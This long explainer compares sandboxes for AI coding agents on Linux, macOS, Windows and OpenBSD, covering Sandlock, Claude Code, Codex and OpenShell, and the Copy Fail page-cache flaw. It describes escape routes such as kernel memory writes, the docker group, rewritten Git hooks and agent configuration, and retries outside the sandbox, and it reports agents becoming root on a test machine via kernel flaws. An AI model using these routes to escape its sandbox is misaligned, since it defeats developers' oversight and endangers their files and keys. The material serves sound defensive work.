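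The guide that describes ABI 12 is dated October 2026, which suggests that ABI 12 belongs to Linux 7.4. According to the Linux kernel change log (2026), Torvalds tagged the first test version of 7.4 around 1 November. In late November, Root.cz still described 7.4 as a development version and expected its release before the end of the year.

No distribution can have shipped these rules in a finished kernel by then, unless it added the new code to an older kernel. Linux 7.0 supports Landlock ABI 8, and Linux 7.2 supports ABI 10. An agent that requests capability rules on a best-effort basis will run on both kernels, but without those rules. For some years, the makers of such agents will therefore have to rely on dropped capabilities and seccomp for most of their customers.

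### Root outside the sandbox

Landlock's rules don't apply to an administrator process that was never in the domain. A backup service running as root outside the domain can therefore read the developer's letters, and so can an intruder who takes over the service.

An attacker who controls the agent can escape its Landlock rules by taking over a service that runs without them, for example by sending it a malformed request. The attacker's code then runs with the service's rights. Landlock's restrictions on sockets and ports help because they reduce the number of services the agent can connect to.

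Root outside the sandbox has no system call to remove the agent's Landlock domain, but it can get around the restrictions. It can open the files itself and pass them to the agent, or mount the home folder inside the project folder. It can also replace the agent's program with a copy that never adopts any rules, or change the boot settings so that Landlock is off after the next restart.

Protecting files from such a process requires a system-wide mechanism. An administrator can write an SELinux policy that restricts the backup service as well, since SELinux applies its policy to every process. The policy must also stop root from changing it.

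### Control of the kernel

Landlock cannot stop an attacker who can write to the kernel's memory. That memory holds the process's Landlock restrictions, called its domain, and the process's credentials point to them. The attacker can erase the pointer or give the process the credentials of another process that has no domain. They can also read the protected files' contents directly from memory or disk.

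Stacking more restrictions doesn't help, because the kernel keeps them all in its own memory. An attacker who can remove one Landlock layer can remove sixteen, along with the seccomp filter and the boundaries between namespaces.

Many privilege escalations exploit a kernel flaw to change the kernel's record of which user a process runs as. An attacker who can change that record can usually also change the one beside it, which holds the process's Landlock domain. It would be a mistake to assume that the sandbox still confines this attacker, even if they are described in an incident report only as a user who "gained root". If the flaw was instead in a program like sudo, the attacker has only root's rights, and the Landlock rules still apply.

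Some kernel flaws are less powerful and let an attacker change only certain data, such as the kernel's copies of file contents, but not the Landlock domain. Before such an attack, Landlock can help by limiting which files and system services the attacker can reach to trigger the flaw. Seccomp helps more, because it can block entire system calls.

### How far lockdown separates root from the kernel

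Lockdown is a kernel mode meant to keep even root from changing the running kernel. It has been part of Linux since version 5.4, released in 2019, and has two levels. At the integrity level, the kernel rejects unsigned modules and unsigned replacement kernels, and it blocks access to the raw memory device, the I/O ports and several other ways to write to its memory. The confidentiality level also blocks interfaces that reveal kernel memory, including /proc/kcore. Root can raise the level while the machine is running but can lower it only by restarting.

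Many distributions turn on lockdown's integrity level when the machine starts with Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks the signatures of the boot loader and the kernel. If an administrator has enabled lockdown only in the boot settings, root can remove the setting and restart the machine without lockdown.

Lockdown is most useful against root inside the sandbox. Landlock keeps the agent away from the letters, and lockdown blocks the easiest ways to remove Landlock. Landlock also helps lockdown, because its file rules and ban on mounting keep the agent from reaching a lot of kernel code that root could otherwise attack.

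Lockdown does much less against root outside the sandbox, because it protects the kernel and not the developer's files. An unconfined root process can still read the letters and replace the agent. Lockdown also depends on root being unable to use the signing keys, but developers who build their own drivers sometimes keep the key for signing them on the same machine, where root can use it.

Kernel flaws are a further weakness, because root can reach far more kernel code than an ordinary user can, and a flaw in any of it might let root write to the kernel's memory despite lockdown. The kernel's developers do not treat most of these flaws as security problems. The threat model in the Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a malicious file system image that triggers a bug when mounted. Only an administrator may mount a disk, so the developers fix this as an ordinary bug and hold the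 administrator responsible for what they mount. Distributors have issued security updates for ways around lockdown, but an attacker who is already root still has more unrepaired bugs to choose from than one who is not.

### What the kernel's developers count as a breach

Torvalds accepted the threat model into the kernel in May 2026, along with new rules for reporting security bugs (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*). The threat model contains two sets of guarantees. The first lets ordinary users keep their files, memory and communications private from each other. The second reserves certain powers for holders of the right capabilities. For example, only holders of CAP_NET_ADMIN may change the network settings or intercept other users' traffic.

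An early version named CAP_SYS_ADMIN as the privilege that separates administrators from other users. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, broadened the wording because many other capabilities give similar power. An agent can therefore still do harm if its launcher removes only CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

Under the threat model, root using a privilege it already has is not a vulnerability. Similarly, a process that gains capabilities in a user namespace can use them within that namespace, but it breaks a guarantee if it uses them to escape the limits on the original user.

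The developers also distinguish breaches from weaknesses. The kernel has many self-protection measures that make it harder to turn a bug into control of the machine. If one of these measures fails, but an attacker would have to break another guarantee before benefiting, the developers call the failure a weakness and fix it like any other bug.

The list of guarantees does not include Landlock or any other sandbox. It covers separation between users, and between ordinary users and administrators, but not between two programs that belong to the same user, which is what the developer wants from a sandbox. If the agent got past its file rules and read the developer's letters, it would gain only access that the developer's account already had. Salaün fixes such faults in Landlock when people report them, but the threat model does not require the project as a whole to treat them as vulnerabilities.

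## macOS and Windows: the same question under other rules

On a Mac, Apple's sandbox, formerly called Seatbelt, can confine the same coding agent to the project folder much as Landlock does on Linux. The agent gives the kernel a profile, a list of allowed and forbidden actions, and the kernel enforces it on the agent and every program the agent starts. As under Landlock, a process can keep using files it has already opened, according to Apple's manual page *SANDBOX(7)*.

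Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, used to open many resources before it entered the sandbox, because its engineers did not know which ones Apple's libraries would need. kerrnel and rsesek describe in a 2020 design document how they listed these resources in the sandbox profile, so that Chromium's helper processes could enter the sandbox before doing anything else.

### Apple's profiles

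*Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) describes two ways for a program to enter the sandbox. Most apps use the App Sandbox, a ready-made profile that Apple requires for every app in its Mac App Store. Developers request exceptions through entitlements, which are permissions built into the app's signature. For example, an image editor needs an entitlement to open the pictures its user selects (The Eclectic Light Company, *sandboxes*, 2026).

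A program can also write its own profile, and many large applications sold outside the store do so, but Apple doesn't support this. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Restricting child process sandbox*, an Apple support engineer says that the public function for it is deprecated and that Apple has never documented the profile format. A company that builds an agent's sandbox this way relies on something Apple could change without notice.

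Profiles identify files by path, whereas Landlock ties a rule to the folder itself. If the developer renames the project folder while the agent is running, a rule with the old path no longer matches. But a profile can forbid actions as well as allow them, so the agent's makers can let it write in the project folder while protecting the version-control settings inside, which a Landlock rule cannot do. A profile can also restrict many things besides files, such as which system services a process may contact.

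A process cannot remove its profile or add a second one. A developer on the same forum found that once a program has adopted a profile, its child processes cannot adopt their own. So if the agent starts a browser to test a web page, the browser cannot apply its usual tighter restrictions to its page-rendering processes. Under Landlock, the browser could add another layer of restrictions.

Apple allows exceptions after a profile takes effect. An unconfined process can issue a token for a file it is allowed to access, and the confined process can use the token if its profile accepts tokens of that kind. Access then depends partly on which tokens the unconfined process issues.

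Programs that macOS starts at the agent's request may also run outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed program asks the system to open an app, macOS launches it as if the user had double-clicked it, according to an answer to *How are child processes sandboxed?* on the Apple Developer Forums. The app is not a child of the sandboxed program, so it does not inherit its profile. A custom profile can block the services that handle such requests.

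### Whether the profile binds root

The macOS sandbox almost certainly still restricts a process running as root, though the best evidence from Apple is indirect. Apple's *File System Details*, an older developer guide, lists the checks macOS makes on a file request. The sandbox check comes first, and macOS denies any request the sandbox forbids. Root's exemption from ordinary permissions appears only in a later check. Linux makes these checks in the opposite order, with the same result.

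Other sources fit this reading. The security company Malwarebytes (2021) describes root on macOS as still bound by mandatory access control, the kernel framework on which Apple built the sandbox. A Mozilla bug report mentions that Apple's sandboxd service runs as root and is itself sandboxed. Vollan (2021), in *[macOS] Grant access in sandbox to 'system-privilege' for root*, asked for an extra sandbox permission for browser processes running as root, which they would not need if root were exempt. The project later closed that report as invalid, so it is the weakest of the three.

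As with Landlock, the profile restricts root only for the actions it covers, so a profile that denies everything by default is much safer than one that forbids only some file writes.

### System Integrity Protection

System Integrity Protection (SIP), which Apple introduced in 2015, stops even root from changing certain parts of macOS. According to Apple's *System Integrity Protection*, the policy applies to every process, whether or not it is sandboxed or has administrator rights.

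Apple's *About System Integrity Protection on your Mac* lists the protected locations: /System, /usr, /bin, /sbin, /var and the apps that come with macOS. Only processes that Apple has signed and given special entitlements, such as its software updater, may change them. Other software can write to /Applications, /Library and /usr/local, where developers often install their tools.

SIP stops an intruder with root from replacing the Mac's system programs, but it does not protect users' home folders. It does not stop the intruder from reading the developer's letters, copying login keys or replacing the agent in /Applications.

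SIP also makes it harder for root to take control of the kernel. According to a 2015 Apple guide, kernel extensions must have a suitable signature, and users can turn SIP off only after starting the Mac in its recovery system. On Macs with Apple processors, the hardware also protects the kernel in memory. An attacker who still gains control of the kernel can defeat the sandbox, as on Linux.

A separate system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) protects some of the user's files. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says that apps need the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. TCC therefore covers any letters the developer keeps in Documents. Login keys are usually in a hidden folder elsewhere in the home folder, and that hidden folder isn't on Apple's list.

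TCC seems to restrict some root processes too. A developer on Apple Developer Forums reported that macOS blocked a root helper from opening a removable disk directly until the user gave the main app Full Disk Access. The same helper worked when the developer started it by hand with sudo. This suggests that access depends on the app responsible for a root process as well as on the process's user account. If a user has given their terminal Full Disk Access, every agent they run there may have it too.

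Apple extended these protections in macOS 27. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* quotes release notes saying that, under SIP, the system now blocks apps by default from opening the data folders of other developers' apps, without asking the user. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, from July 2026, reports similar protection for a few unsandboxed apps, including Firefox; Terminal could no longer open its profile folder. Apple also moved the user's TCC settings where an attacker with Full Disk Access cannot change them.

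### Tokens, integrity levels and AppContainer

On Windows, every process has a token that records its user, groups and privileges, and every file has a list of who may use it. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the token against the list. Child processes normally get a copy of their parent's token, including any restrictions in it.

Windows has three ways to restrict a process through its token:

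- **A restricted token** is a copy of a token with some rights taken out. The program that creates it can remove privileges and stop a group, such as Administrators, from granting access. It can also add a second list of identities, in which case Windows checks each request against both the normal identities and the second list, and both must pass.
- **Integrity levels** rank processes and files by trustworthiness. A process at the low level cannot change files at the medium level, where most of a user's files are. But as BeyondTrust's *Application Sandboxing in Windows 8* points out, low-integrity processes in Windows Vista and 7 could still read them. This would protect the developer's letters from changes but would not stop the agent from copying the login keys.
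- **AppContainer**, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, blocks reading as well as writing. Each container has its own identity, and a file must grant access to that identity, or to a group of containers, as well as to the user. Salaün notes that AppContainer also isolates a program's network access, devices and windows.

AppContainer is the closest of these to Landlock, but it stores part of its policy on the files. To let the agent write in the project folder, the program that launches it must add the container to the folder's access list. The entry remains after the agent exits unless somebody removes it. The launcher must also start the agent inside the container, whereas Landlock and Apple's sandbox let a running process confine itself.

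### What Microsoft promises to repair

*Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised on 20 May 2026, lists the separations that Microsoft treats as security boundaries. If a reported flaw breaks one of these boundaries and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to release a security update. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a fix for a later version of Windows.

Microsoft lists AppContainer as a security boundary. Its stated goal is that a process inside one cannot access or tamper with code and data outside it, except as the container's permissions allow. If the developer's agent runs in an AppContainer without administrator rights and finds a way to read the login keys, Microsoft would probably treat this as a security flaw.

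Microsoft's list of security boundaries does not include restricted tokens or integrity levels, and Microsoft says that components are not boundaries by default unless it names them. A sandbox built only from these two can still be useful. Microsoft may fix an escape that breaks another boundary, such as the one between users, but it gives the agent's makers no promise about the sandbox itself.

Microsoft does not defend the line between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, called the NT kernel. Its kernel boundary covers only processes without administrator rights, and Microsoft now states that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary" for the NT kernel. Microsoft reasons that administrators already control the machine's security and can turn off protections or uninstall updates. In an older scale for ranking bugs, Microsoft likewise wrote that administrator scenarios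 ["do not have security concerns by definition"](Microsoft).

The exception is the Secure Kernel, a small second kernel that Windows isolates from the main one through virtualisation. Microsoft added it to the kernel boundary in October 2024, and that part of the boundary applies to administrators too. In May 2026 it added a promise that an attacker with administrator rights should not be able to export, in plain text, private keys protected this way. The promise doesn't cover ordinary files or rule out such an attacker using a key while on the machine.

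These rules don't settle whether Microsoft would treat an escape by an agent with administrator rights inside an AppContainer as a security flaw. The goal for AppContainer makes no exception for administrators, but Microsoft's explanation of the administrator-to-kernel line covers any attack in which the attacker has administrator access, so Microsoft might decline to treat the escape as one. In its guidance on Windows containers, Microsoft says it considers a similar escape, made through an administrator process, a non-security bug.

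Gaining administrator rights may also be easier than the developer expects. Windows normally gives an administrator two tokens at login, one with ordinary rights for everyday work and one with full rights. Microsoft classes User Account Control, the prompt shown before a program gets the full token, as defence in depth, an extra layer that it does not promise to repair, rather than as a security boundary. Both tokens share one user profile, which Microsoft has acknowledged was a major design compromise. An unconfined agent running under an administrator's everyday token therefore faces a weaker barrier to full rights than one running under a separate, ordinary account.

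An administrator outside the sandbox can reach other users' files. ADMIN Magazine's *Security boundaries in Windows* notes that administrators can change the access rights on those files at any time. Windows' Controlled Folder Access feature protects chosen folders from suspicious apps, but Microsoft classes this as defence in depth too.

### A simpler design in OpenBSD

OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, has two system calls for this. With pledge, a program names which of about three dozen groups of operations it will still need. According to OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)*, the kernel kills the process for most attempts to do anything else, and the program cannot regain what it has given up. With unveil, the program lists the folders it may use and whether it may read, write, execute or create files there. When a pledged program launches another, the new one starts without pledge restrictions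 unless its parent has set some for it, so the agent's makers would have to set them before running the model's commands. The rules are meant to hold against root as well. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that reviews the system's defences, OpenBSD 7.9 (2026) closed a gap that had let an attacker with root reach files the rules should have blocked. OpenBSD's securelevel setting also keeps even root from writing to the kernel's memory by default.

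### The four systems compared

| System | Who may set the rules | Do they bind an administrator inside the sandbox? | Do the system's makers defend the line between administrator and kernel? | What an unconfined administrator can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (Landlock) | Any process, for itself and its later children | Yes, for the actions they cover | Not by default; lockdown adds some protection | All files, unless a system-wide policy such as SELinux forbids it |
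| macOS (Apple's sandbox) | Any process, for itself, though Apple supports only the App Sandbox | Almost certainly, for the actions they cover | Yes, through SIP, signed kernel extensions and hardware protection | Login keys and many other user files; TCC may block some folders, and SIP prevents changes to system files |
| Windows (AppContainer) | The program that starts the process | The stated goal has no exception, but Microsoft may not repair an escape | No for the main kernel, yes for the Secure Kernel | Any user's files, but not the plain text of specially protected keys |
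| OpenBSD (pledge and unveil) | Any process, for itself | Yes, by design | In part, through securelevel | Any user's files |

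## Sandboxes built for AI coding agents

A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and the rights they need change as it works. Installing a project's libraries requires network access, while running its tests usually doesn't. With one fixed set of rules, the developer must either allow network access for both or block the installation.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox in which a second program can decide some requests while a command is running. The sandbox needs neither administrator rights nor a container image. Cong Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, the company behind the tool, and Yusheng Zheng works at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

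### Fixed rules and a supervisor

Sandlock makes each decision as early as it safely can. If a decision can be made before the command starts, Sandlock turns it into a fixed rule that the kernel enforces alone. Landlock handles folders, TCP ports and contact with other processes, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Sandlock refuses to run on a kernel with a Landlock ABI below 6, whereas best-effort programs run with weaker protection without warning.

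The remaining decisions go to a supervisor, an ordinary process that starts the command and stays outside its sandbox. Seccomp can pause a system call and ask another process what to do with it. Suppose the agent runs a command that connects to a library download site, and the developer has permitted only that site:

1. The supervisor creates a child process, which adopts the fixed rules and waits. It starts the command only once the supervisor is ready to receive its calls.
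2. When the command tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and compares the copy with its list. Sandlock looked up the site's address when the sandbox started, so a later change in DNS cannot redirect the command.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor duplicates the command's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.

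The supervisor makes the connection itself to avoid a race. If it let the kernel continue the call, the kernel would read the address from the command's memory again, and another thread could have changed it by then. The supervisor can't start a new program on the command's behalf, so it freezes every process that shares the command's memory before reading the new program's arguments. If it can't freeze them, it denies the call.

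The agent's developers can attach their own code to the supervisor, for instance to withdraw network access when the tests begin. This code can check which program is starting and with what arguments. Wang and Zheng treat that information only as a hint, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. The protection has to come from the tighter rules that the hint triggers.

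Sandlock can also divide a task into stages, each with its own sandbox. Wang and Zheng worry most about an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out, because instructions planted in that text could make it leak the data. Sandlock can deny network access to the stage that reads a stranger's web page and keep the page from the stage that has network access. But a hijacked stage still controls what it passes to the next one, and the developer has to find a workable way to divide the task.

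### What the sandbox costs

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They timed a command that prints a line of text, taking the median of 20 runs. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the command's running time. Docker, the most common container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish.

They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 simultaneous clients sending 100,000 requests with 256-byte values. The median of five runs was 75,200 writes per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Reads were slightly faster under Sandlock, at 74,200 per second against 73,900, which shows that the differences are noise. Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed.

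The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the supervisor did little beyond opening the database's network port. Wang and Zheng tested the supervisor separately by sending short messages back and forth while it checked each one. The checks raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. That delay would slow a busy database, but it is negligible for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for its language model.

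Their security test was much smaller, with ten requests that Sandlock should allow, refuse or limit, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders. Sandlock handled all ten correctly, which shows that the rules work as written, but nobody in the test was trying to break out.

### The supervisor as a target

Wang and Zheng assume that the confined process may run code an attacker has influenced or handle data an attacker controls. They trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that uses it. They exclude "kernel vulnerabilities, side channels, privileged local attackers, and deliberate exhaustion of global kernel resources". They write that "a microVM remains the right answer" for services where hostile customers share a machine.

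An attacker confined by Sandlock can try to attack the supervisor even without administrator rights. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's rights, and it reads addresses, web requests and other data that the command supplies. A bug in the code that reads this data could give the attacker full access to the developer's account. A sandbox made only of fixed rules doesn't have this weakness. Sandlock reduces the risk by being small, at about 7,000 lines, and by using Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

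An attacker with root inside the sandbox still can't trace or signal the supervisor, because Landlock blocks both. The seccomp filter still sends the same system calls to the supervisor. But the supervisor runs as an ordinary user, and the kernel doesn't normally let such a process freeze or inspect one that belongs to root, so Sandlock would probably refuse the calls it could no longer check. The greater danger is a capability that gives access to the kernel, such as the one for loading modules, if the seccomp filter allows the matching system call.

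An attacker with root access outside the sandbox can rewrite the supervisor's memory so that it approves every request. Killing the supervisor would achieve less, because the kernel then rejects system calls that need the supervisor's approval, and the Landlock rules stay in force. An attacker who controls the kernel can bypass the supervisor.

### Claude Code, Codex and OpenShell

Anthropic includes a sandbox in its agent, Claude Code, but leaves it off until the developer turns it on. OpenAI's agent, Codex, applies one by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenShell, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a separate product that can run several companies' agents. The table lists each sandbox's default rules when it is on.

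| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp, usually in a container |
| On macOS | Apple's sandbox | Apple's sandbox | Landlock and seccomp in a Linux virtual machine |
| May read | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer | Listed system folders and its work folders |
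| May write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders | Its work folder and a temporary folder |
| Network | Asks before each new site | Off | Only listed destinations |
| Runs as | The developer | The developer, or a separate account on Windows | A separate account that cannot be root |

Bubblewrap uses namespaces to give a command its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only. Codex used Landlock for its file rules when Willison (2025) described it in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* in November 2025, but it has since switched to bubblewrap. One benefit is that bubblewrap can make a single subfolder of the project read-only, which a Landlock rule cannot do.

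The switch also adds a risk, because bubblewrap needs user namespaces, which expose more kernel code to attack. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict them for that reason. Anthropic tells developers to exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests turning it off for the whole machine. Anthropic's advice is better, because OpenAI's opens that kernel code to every program the developer runs.

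Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks (commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set points) and the add-on programs that give the model extra tools. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside. The developer normally has to approve the retry, but not if an earlier rule already allows the command. Administrators can disable both the unsandboxed default and the retries.

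Developers can also turn off Claude Code's permission prompts. The retry then needs no approval, and sandboxed commands can reach any site by default. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says to run such sessions only with the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the sandbox. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode as root.

Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows itself, and Anthropic directs users to WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Codex has one, and Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI built its own. AppContainer suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may call any tool on the machine. Using low integrity levels would have required opening the project folder to every low-integrity process, not just Codex.

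The first Windows version of OpenAI's Codex sandbox used restricted tokens and needed no administrator rights, but it could only discourage network use, by giving commands false proxy settings that programs could ignore. The current version asks for administrator rights once, during setup, to create separate user accounts and a firewall rule. Codex then runs commands under those accounts with restricted tokens. The separate accounts also help protect files, because Microsoft defends the boundary between users but not restricted tokens.

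OpenShell is the strictest of the three about files and accounts. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, it rejects any configuration that would run the agent as root. Its supervisor starts with administrator rights inside the container, uses them to set up the network, and then blocks itself from mounting disks or loading kernel modules. It drops root's identity before applying Landlock to the agent. By default, though, OpenShell treats Landlock as best effort. If the kernel lacks it, the agent runs without those file rules and OpenShell logs a serious warning. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start.

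NVIDIA also claims that agents in OpenShell have "no path to privilege escalation", which is too strong. The sandbox has no sudo or similar programs, which removes the usual paths, but a flaw in the shared kernel could still provide one. OpenShell can also run agents in microVMs, which would add a second kernel between the agent and the host.

### Why ordinary commands matter most

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for ordinary mishaps: a command that deletes the wrong folder, reads a login key, contacts an attacker's server, or downloads and runs an unreviewed script. None of these needs root. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page usually wants the developer's keys or source code, and one ordinary command can copy either.

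File and network rules stop such a command whatever led the agent to run it, so protection doesn't depend on the model recognising a planted instruction or the developer spotting one bad command among hundreds of harmless ones. OpenAI likewise presents its sandbox as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people who must confirm every small step soon stop reading what they confirm.

Startup time and the need for administrator rights are also a large part of the argument. Wang and Zheng estimate that a container without root takes about 300 milliseconds to start, and an agent would face that delay with every command if each had its own container. Many developers can't use administrator rights freely on their work computers. A sandbox that starts in 5 milliseconds without those rights can be on for every command, which may prevent more harm than a stronger one that people find too slow to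 use.

This is a good argument about the most common failures, although capable agents have also exploited kernel flaws. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they became root on their own test machine. The argument is weaker for an agent that keeps looking for another way to do something after the sandbox blocks it. Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, thinks that treating the agent as an adversary calls for tighter security, and worries more about how fast agents react than how clever they are, because they may be able to use a gap that is open only for an instant.

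Sakkinen recommends protecting the home folder with a simple file sandbox, inside a container whose system files the developer can throw away. The agent may even use sudo in the container without a password, because the damage stays there. For the container, Sakkinen suggests Google's gVisor, which handles a program's system calls in its own kernel, so most of them never reach the host kernel.

### Administrator rights that need no flaw

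An agent may be able to become root on the developer's laptop without exploiting a kernel flaw, by using administrator rights the developer left available to it. It could do this without hostile intent, just to finish its task.

**Docker.** Docker's background service normally runs as root and starts containers for anyone who may connect to its socket. A container can include any folder on the host, so anyone with this access can read and change every file on the machine. Linux systems usually give the access to members of the docker group. Adding a developer to that group makes every unconfined program in their account as powerful as root. The no_new_privs setting doesn't prevent this, because the service already runs as root.

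People join the Docker group for convenience. NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* tells users to add themselves to it if Docker refuses their requests. This gives the agent inside OpenShell no extra access unless someone also gives it the Docker socket, but it would give much more access to a second agent that the developer runs without a sandbox.

The best defence is to keep the account that runs agents out of the docker group. A developer who needs containers can use Docker's rootless mode, which runs the service under an ordinary account, or put Docker in a virtual machine. The sandbox should also block Docker's socket. Anthropic warns that access to the socket amounts to access to the host, but on Linux, Claude Code blocks such sockets only if the developer has installed the optional seccomp filter. Sandlock accepts some kernels that are too old for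 Landlock to block these sockets. On those kernels, Sandlock's supervisor would have to refuse the connection.

**Stored credentials.** The developer's computer may hold a script containing an administrator password, a key that logs in to servers as root, or a token for the company's cloud account. The sandbox may stop the agent from using sudo there even with the right password, but the agent can use a key or token wherever the network rules let it connect. By default, Claude Code and Codex allow commands to read most such files. Anthropic doesn't supply a built-in list of credentials to protect, so developers have to name each one.

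Once they have done so, Claude Code can hide the file from sandboxed commands and remove secrets from the settings that commands inherit. It can also give a command a placeholder and insert the real token only when a request leaves for an approved site. On macOS it cannot use placeholders for files, so it blocks access to the files instead. OpenShell uses a similar method for the language model key, so the agent never receives the key.

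Hiding a token prevents the agent from copying it, but the agent can still use it, for example to delete the company's servers if the token has that right. The developer should therefore give the agent tokens with narrow rights and short lives, and remove administrator credentials from the machine where possible. Sudo should always ask for a password, since a hook or a retried command outside the sandbox could otherwise become root at once.

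The agent has to write in the project folder, and programs outside the sandbox later read and trust the files there. Git can run small programs called hooks when the developer saves a version, and code editors can run tasks listed in a project's settings. If the agent changes a hook or a task, its code runs with the developer's full rights. If the developer runs the project's installer with sudo, anything the agent put in that installer runs as root.

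Claude Code and Codex both make some of these files read-only. Codex protects the project's whole Git folder and two folders of agent settings. Claude Code protects Git's hooks and configuration but leaves the rest of the Git folder writable, so the agent can still make commits. It also protects editor settings, shell startup scripts, and most of its own configuration. If the agent could edit that configuration, it could give itself new permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

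The lists have gaps. On Linux, Anthropic's wider sandbox, which covers the whole agent, draws up its list only at launch, so if the agent downloads another project during the session, the hooks in that project are not protected. On macOS, the sandbox checks each write as it happens, so it covers new files too. Developers can also create a gap by letting a tool such as Docker Compose run outside the sandbox. Docker Compose takes its instructions from a file that is often in the project folder, where the agent can rewrite them.

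No list can cover the project's own code, because changing it is the agent's job. The developer can either run that code only inside the sandbox or read the changes before running it anywhere else. Anthropic advises reviewing every writable folder after the agent has worked unattended. Sandlock can make this easier by writing a command's changes to a separate place, where the developer can inspect them before accepting or discarding them. Sandlock cannot take back anything the command has already sent over the network.

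## Copy Fail and related flaws: when permission to read becomes power to write

The kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, because memory is much faster than a disk. When the developer's agent runs a compiler from /usr, the kernel reads the compiler from disk once. Every later program that reads or runs that file gets the copy in memory.

All processes share this copy to save memory. Sharing is normally safe because a process must open a file for writing before changing it, which triggers the permission checks.

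Containers on the same machine also share the page cache, because namespaces do not give each container its own. Many containers use the same read-only image layers, and the kernel keeps one cached copy of each file in those layers. When a container changes such a file normally, OverlayFS first makes a private copy for that container.

In 2026, researchers disclosed three Linux flaws: Copy Fail on 29 April, Dirty Frag on 7 May and Fragnesia on 13 May. Each let an ordinary user change the cached copy of a file that the user only had permission to read. Dirty Pipe, a 2022 flaw, had the same effect but a different cause. According to Xint Code, the team at the security company Theori that found Copy Fail, Dirty Pipe affected only kernels from version 5.8 onwards, while Copy Fail affected every kernel from 2017 to 2026.

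### What Copy Fail gave an ordinary user

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, reports in its advisory *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) that a user could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any file they could read. An attacker could repeat this to replace a whole section of a program. The people who found the flaw demonstrated it on su, which, like sudo, runs as root and normally asks for a password. Their altered version made the user root without asking for one.

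Many kernel exploits work only on certain versions, or need lucky timing and sometimes crash the machine. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) reports that one short script worked unchanged on recent versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. Attackers were using the flaw within about a week, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The flawed code altered the copy of the file in memory without marking it as changed, so the kernel never wrote the alteration to disk. The altered copy disappeared when the machine restarted or the kernel reused the memory, but by then an attacker with root could have made lasting changes elsewhere.

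CERT/CC says the alteration could get past tools that check files for tampering. According to Xint Code's more precise account, a checker on the running machine would see the altered contents while they lasted, because it reads files through the page cache like any other program. Someone who examined the disk afterwards would find the original file.

Xint Code's *Copy Fail* lists "agent sandboxes" among the systems to patch first and puts single-user laptops last, because the only user already controls the machine. That ranking doesn't suit a laptop with a coding agent, because the agent runs commands that nobody has reviewed, and any of them could exploit the flaw.

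### How the fault arose and how Theori found it

Im traces Copy Fail to three changes in the kernel's encryption code. In 2011, developers added a routine for encrypted network traffic that used the caller's output memory as scratch space. This was harmless while only the kernel called the routine. In 2015, they opened this kind of encryption to ordinary programs through an interface called AF_ALG, which could take its input directly from a file's cached pages. In 2017, an optimisation let the output area include some of those input pages, so the routine could write its scratch data into the file's cached pages.

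CERT/CC gives Linux 4.17 as the first affected version. That seems too late, since Ubuntu's advisory, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026), lists 4.15 kernels as affected.

The fault went unnoticed for almost nine years. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, had studied AF_ALG and suspected that cached file pages in the encryption code were a neglected source of flaws. Theori gave that observation to Xint Code, its AI tool for auditing software, and used it to scan the kernel's whole cryptographic subsystem. According to Theori, the scan took about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most serious finding. That hour does not include Lee's earlier work, which guided the scan.

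Theori reported the flaw on 23 March, and the kernel's developers merged a fix on 1 April. On the day the flaw was publicly disclosed, Ubuntu released an update that switched off the affected part of the kernel, and it released repaired kernels later. Docker (2026), in a post dated 27 May, still described Ubuntu as lacking a kernel fix. If that was up to date, Ubuntu's users waited at least eight weeks for a repaired kernel after the developers merged the fix, including four weeks after the exploit was public.

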